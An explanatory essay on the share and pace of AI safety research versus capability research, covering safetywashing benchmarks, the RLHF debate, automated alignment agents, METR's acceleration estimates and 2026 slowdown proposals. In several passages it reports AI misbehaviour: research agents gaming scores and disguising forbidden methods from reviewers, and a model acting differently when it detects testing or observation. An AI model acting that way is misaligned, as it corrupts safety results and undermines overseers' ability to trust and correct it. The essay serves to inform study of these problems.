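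Paper counts probably overstate safety's share of AI research, because companies have a strong reason to keep better training methods secret and less reason to hide safety results. Safety papers are also spread unevenly across topics. Of the 2,328 presented at the three conferences since 2019, 657 were about interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model), 34 were about scheming and deception, and nine were about control, which means getting useful work from an AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Much of the work on these topics appears outside conferences. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measured the safety share of AI companies' publications, but warned that the connection between this number and what people want to know is doubtful.

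### Safety scores that rise with capability

A better measure might be whether models are becoming safer, but a safety test can measure capability by accident. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined how often this happens. For each of dozens of models, they combined results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted average that best captures the differences between models. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

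| Relation to capability | What the benchmarks measured |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Truthfulness, knowledge of ethics, how much people like the answers, resistance to a fixed set of tricky questions |
| Weak | Social bias, resistance to attacks adapted to the model, one measure of whether confidence matches accuracy |
| Negative | Resistance to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), lack of knowledge useful for weapons |

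The truthfulness benchmark, for example, tested models on common misconceptions, so a model that knows more scores higher without being more honest. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks also rose with the computing power used in training. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains in capability as gains in safety. They recommended defining safety research by goals separable from general capability.

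A property such as truthfulness can be important even if it correlates strongly with capability. But if more capable models become more truthful without special effort, donors can spend their money elsewhere. The correlation is also hard to interpret because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, so some of the apparent effect of capability could come from safety work.

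In 2025, Ren and colleagues returned to the problem with a benchmark called MASK, which first establishes what a model believes and then tests whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so progress in one doesn't guarantee progress in the other.

### The dispute over human feedback

Sometimes it is unclear which side a whole method belongs to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second model learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

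1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores two points higher, for example, people should prefer it about 88 percent of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in 2023. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for people to evaluate its actions and train it to take the ones they rate highly. In his view, researchers had to make this method work before they could study where it fails, such as when people can't tell whether an action is good. He also argued that holding it back would make people underestimate AI for longer, which would slow progress at first but make later progress more abrupt. He didn't claim that every improvement in RLHF improves alignment.

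Christiano thought reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mattered little commercially, because training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well. A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic thought ChatGPT differed from the earlier GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and the critic guessed that these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research.

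A participant in the discussion doubted that RLHF depended on safety researchers, and thought the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have built it, or something equally good, anyway. If so, safety researchers deserve less blame for the race, but also less credit for the method. If others would have developed RLHF a year later, its effects on safety and capability research both came a year early, and the question is which gained more from that year. The same participant said that most follow-up work on RLHF had not worked well with GPT-3. The commercial benefit came as soon as ChatGPT was on sale, so capability research probably gained more in the short run.

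The long-run benefit to safety depends on whether pleasing an evaluator makes a system safe. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story of a model that OpenAI trained to write cheerful text. The model learned that wedding parties were the most cheerful subject and described one whatever the prompt. People could easily see that this was wrong, but they may not notice when a much more capable system does something that only looks good.

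### AI agents as safety researchers

Yudkowsky's premise that safety research must proceed in sequence would matter less if machines could do many steps quickly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to correct ten known faults in small language models. The faults were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

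For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the faulty model for about half an hour on one processor and post the result for the others to build on. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On each benchmark the score was

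(new result − old result) / (1 − old result),

so a model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would score one half. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if a method achieves nothing on any one of them.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they helped with almost every fault.

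For seven of the faults, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods. The researchers had 2.5 years of experience on average, and each could spend up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At $4 an hour for each agent, that comes to about $130 in model fees, compared with $1,200 for a researcher who used all eight hours at $150 an hour.

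Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. This difference alone favours the agents. If 150 worthless methods were each scored with a random error of about 5 points, the best would appear to improve the score by about 13 points. The human researchers may also have been weaker than the best researchers at the leading companies.

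Another result is more informative about which kind of labour is scarce. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Guidance from experienced researchers may therefore already be unnecessary for faults that a benchmark can measure. But the agents were developing ideas that people had already published. All of them had first read the human literature, and 98 percent of their methods against sycophancy built on a single earlier approach.

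A smaller test came closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an audit that covered only the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The early version had already received some alignment training.

### How much AI speeds up capability research

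The best evidence on the other side comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the earlier period was March 2024 to October 2025, and METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

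Anthropic's estimates were somewhat lower. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and a later one of about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

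Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, those who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence. Still, the two figures can both be true if AI helps with only part of the work. If it speeds up a share s of the work by a factor m and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed is

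1 / (1 − s + s/m).

With m at 12 and s at 55 percent, the overall speed is 2.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company said it might "imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had passed an early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the models' catastrophic risk was low.

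Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the acceleration could show rivals how to go faster. So even research into how fast the danger is growing can speed up capability work.

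### Which side gains more from AI labour

Nobody has measured the acceleration of safety research in the same way. To fill this gap, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies compare safety and capability research directly, by testing AI on both and surveying staff productivity. They also suggest counting researchers and tracking how companies divide their computing power.

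Chan and colleagues think safety may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to check. A capability researcher can see whether a model solves more problems, but a model that hides its misbehaviour can make a failed safety method look successful. There are already signs of this problem. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

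Suppose AI can do 55 percent of capability research but only 30 percent of safety research, in each case 12 times as fast as people. By the formula above, capability research then runs at twice its old speed and safety research at 1.4 times. Even with infinitely fast AI, they would run at only 2.2 and 1.4 times their old speeds. Faster AI therefore does little for safety unless researchers also make more of the work easy to check, for example by building reliable tests for deception.

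Chen and colleagues see similar limits. Agents can't reduce a fault that nobody has a benchmark for, and some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. The 150 or so trials for each fault in their experiment used about 75 hours of processor time, which is enough for only one trial that lasts three days. They worry that safety will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

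An automated researcher might also cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, but some tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. A more determined agent could tamper with the scoring. Such cheating harms safety research more than capability research, because customers tend to notice when a capability gain isn't real, while a false safety result may go unnoticed until something goes badly wrong.

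The balance could also favour protection in some areas. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that predicts when and how people will attempt attacks. If such forecasting is easier to automate than weapon design, automation would produce the defence first. But they warn that governments may adapt no faster than before, which is the situation in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample.

Companies divide their AI labour between safety research and capability research by allocating computing power, which both agents and experiments need. Promises about this division are easy to break. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

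### The 2026 calls to pace the frontier

The other way to change the balance is to slow capability research. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, while it improved its monitoring and secured its research environments. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was also on hold.

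On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow the improvement of its models enough for safety research and independent evaluation to catch up, according to The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026). PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the plan within hours. The Indian Express also lists Google DeepMind as a supporter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

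Some objections were about the companies' motives. Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, told PYMNTS that most business customers don't use the newest models, so the leading companies could save billions by training fewer of them and selling what they have. A slowdown might also bring regulation that hurts their cheaper rivals. These incentives are a reason to distrust the companies' stated motives, but they don't show that slowing down would be a mistake, and companies are more likely to slow down if it is profitable.

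Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that a speed limit is hard to define because nobody can measure the frontier. OpenAI later proposed using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI published the perplexity figures for its own base models over time.

The most common objection to slowing American AI is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would cost the United States part of its lead but probably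 not all of it. This weakens the objection to a modest slowdown, but it has little bearing on a halt of several years, during which Chinese companies could catch up and then move ahead on their own.

Competition among American companies may be a greater obstacle. Rodriguez argues that a company which holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to be the first to do so. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

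### What had happened by December

Anthropic nevertheless went first, with Amodei announcing on 30 November that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The company had already moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, compliance and monitoring, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and was moving more than 100 others. That is a large shift compared with McAleese's estimate of 600 technical safety staff worldwide in 2025, although not all of those moved will do research.

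Amodei also asked for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. Under these laws, the government could block a model that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. By early December, these were all still proposals.

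Critics raised several objections to the plan. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, and that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Companies also kept releasing new models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, others from OpenAI and Google later that month. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that Amodei asserts, but does not show, that AI can be built safely. It also notes that the evaluators now inside the companies lack the full access they were promised.

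The delay is small compared with the acceleration that METR measured. If Anthropic were working at twice its old speed and stopped all capability research for six weeks, it would still average almost 1.8 times its old speed over the year. In practice, smaller capability experiments continue during the delay, and safety tests of the new model also have to wait.

Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to what Muehlhauser and Salamon had in mind. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will use it for alignment and security research but not for research that makes later models more capable. METR's report mentions three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, or about one every six weeks. If each advanced the frontier, safety researchers would have the newest model to themselves about a third of the time. If a new model makes researchers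 10 percent faster than the last one did, the rule would slow capability research by about 3 percent. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading company, which would have a much larger effect because, at the present pace, the next model would be ready before the wait for the last one ended.
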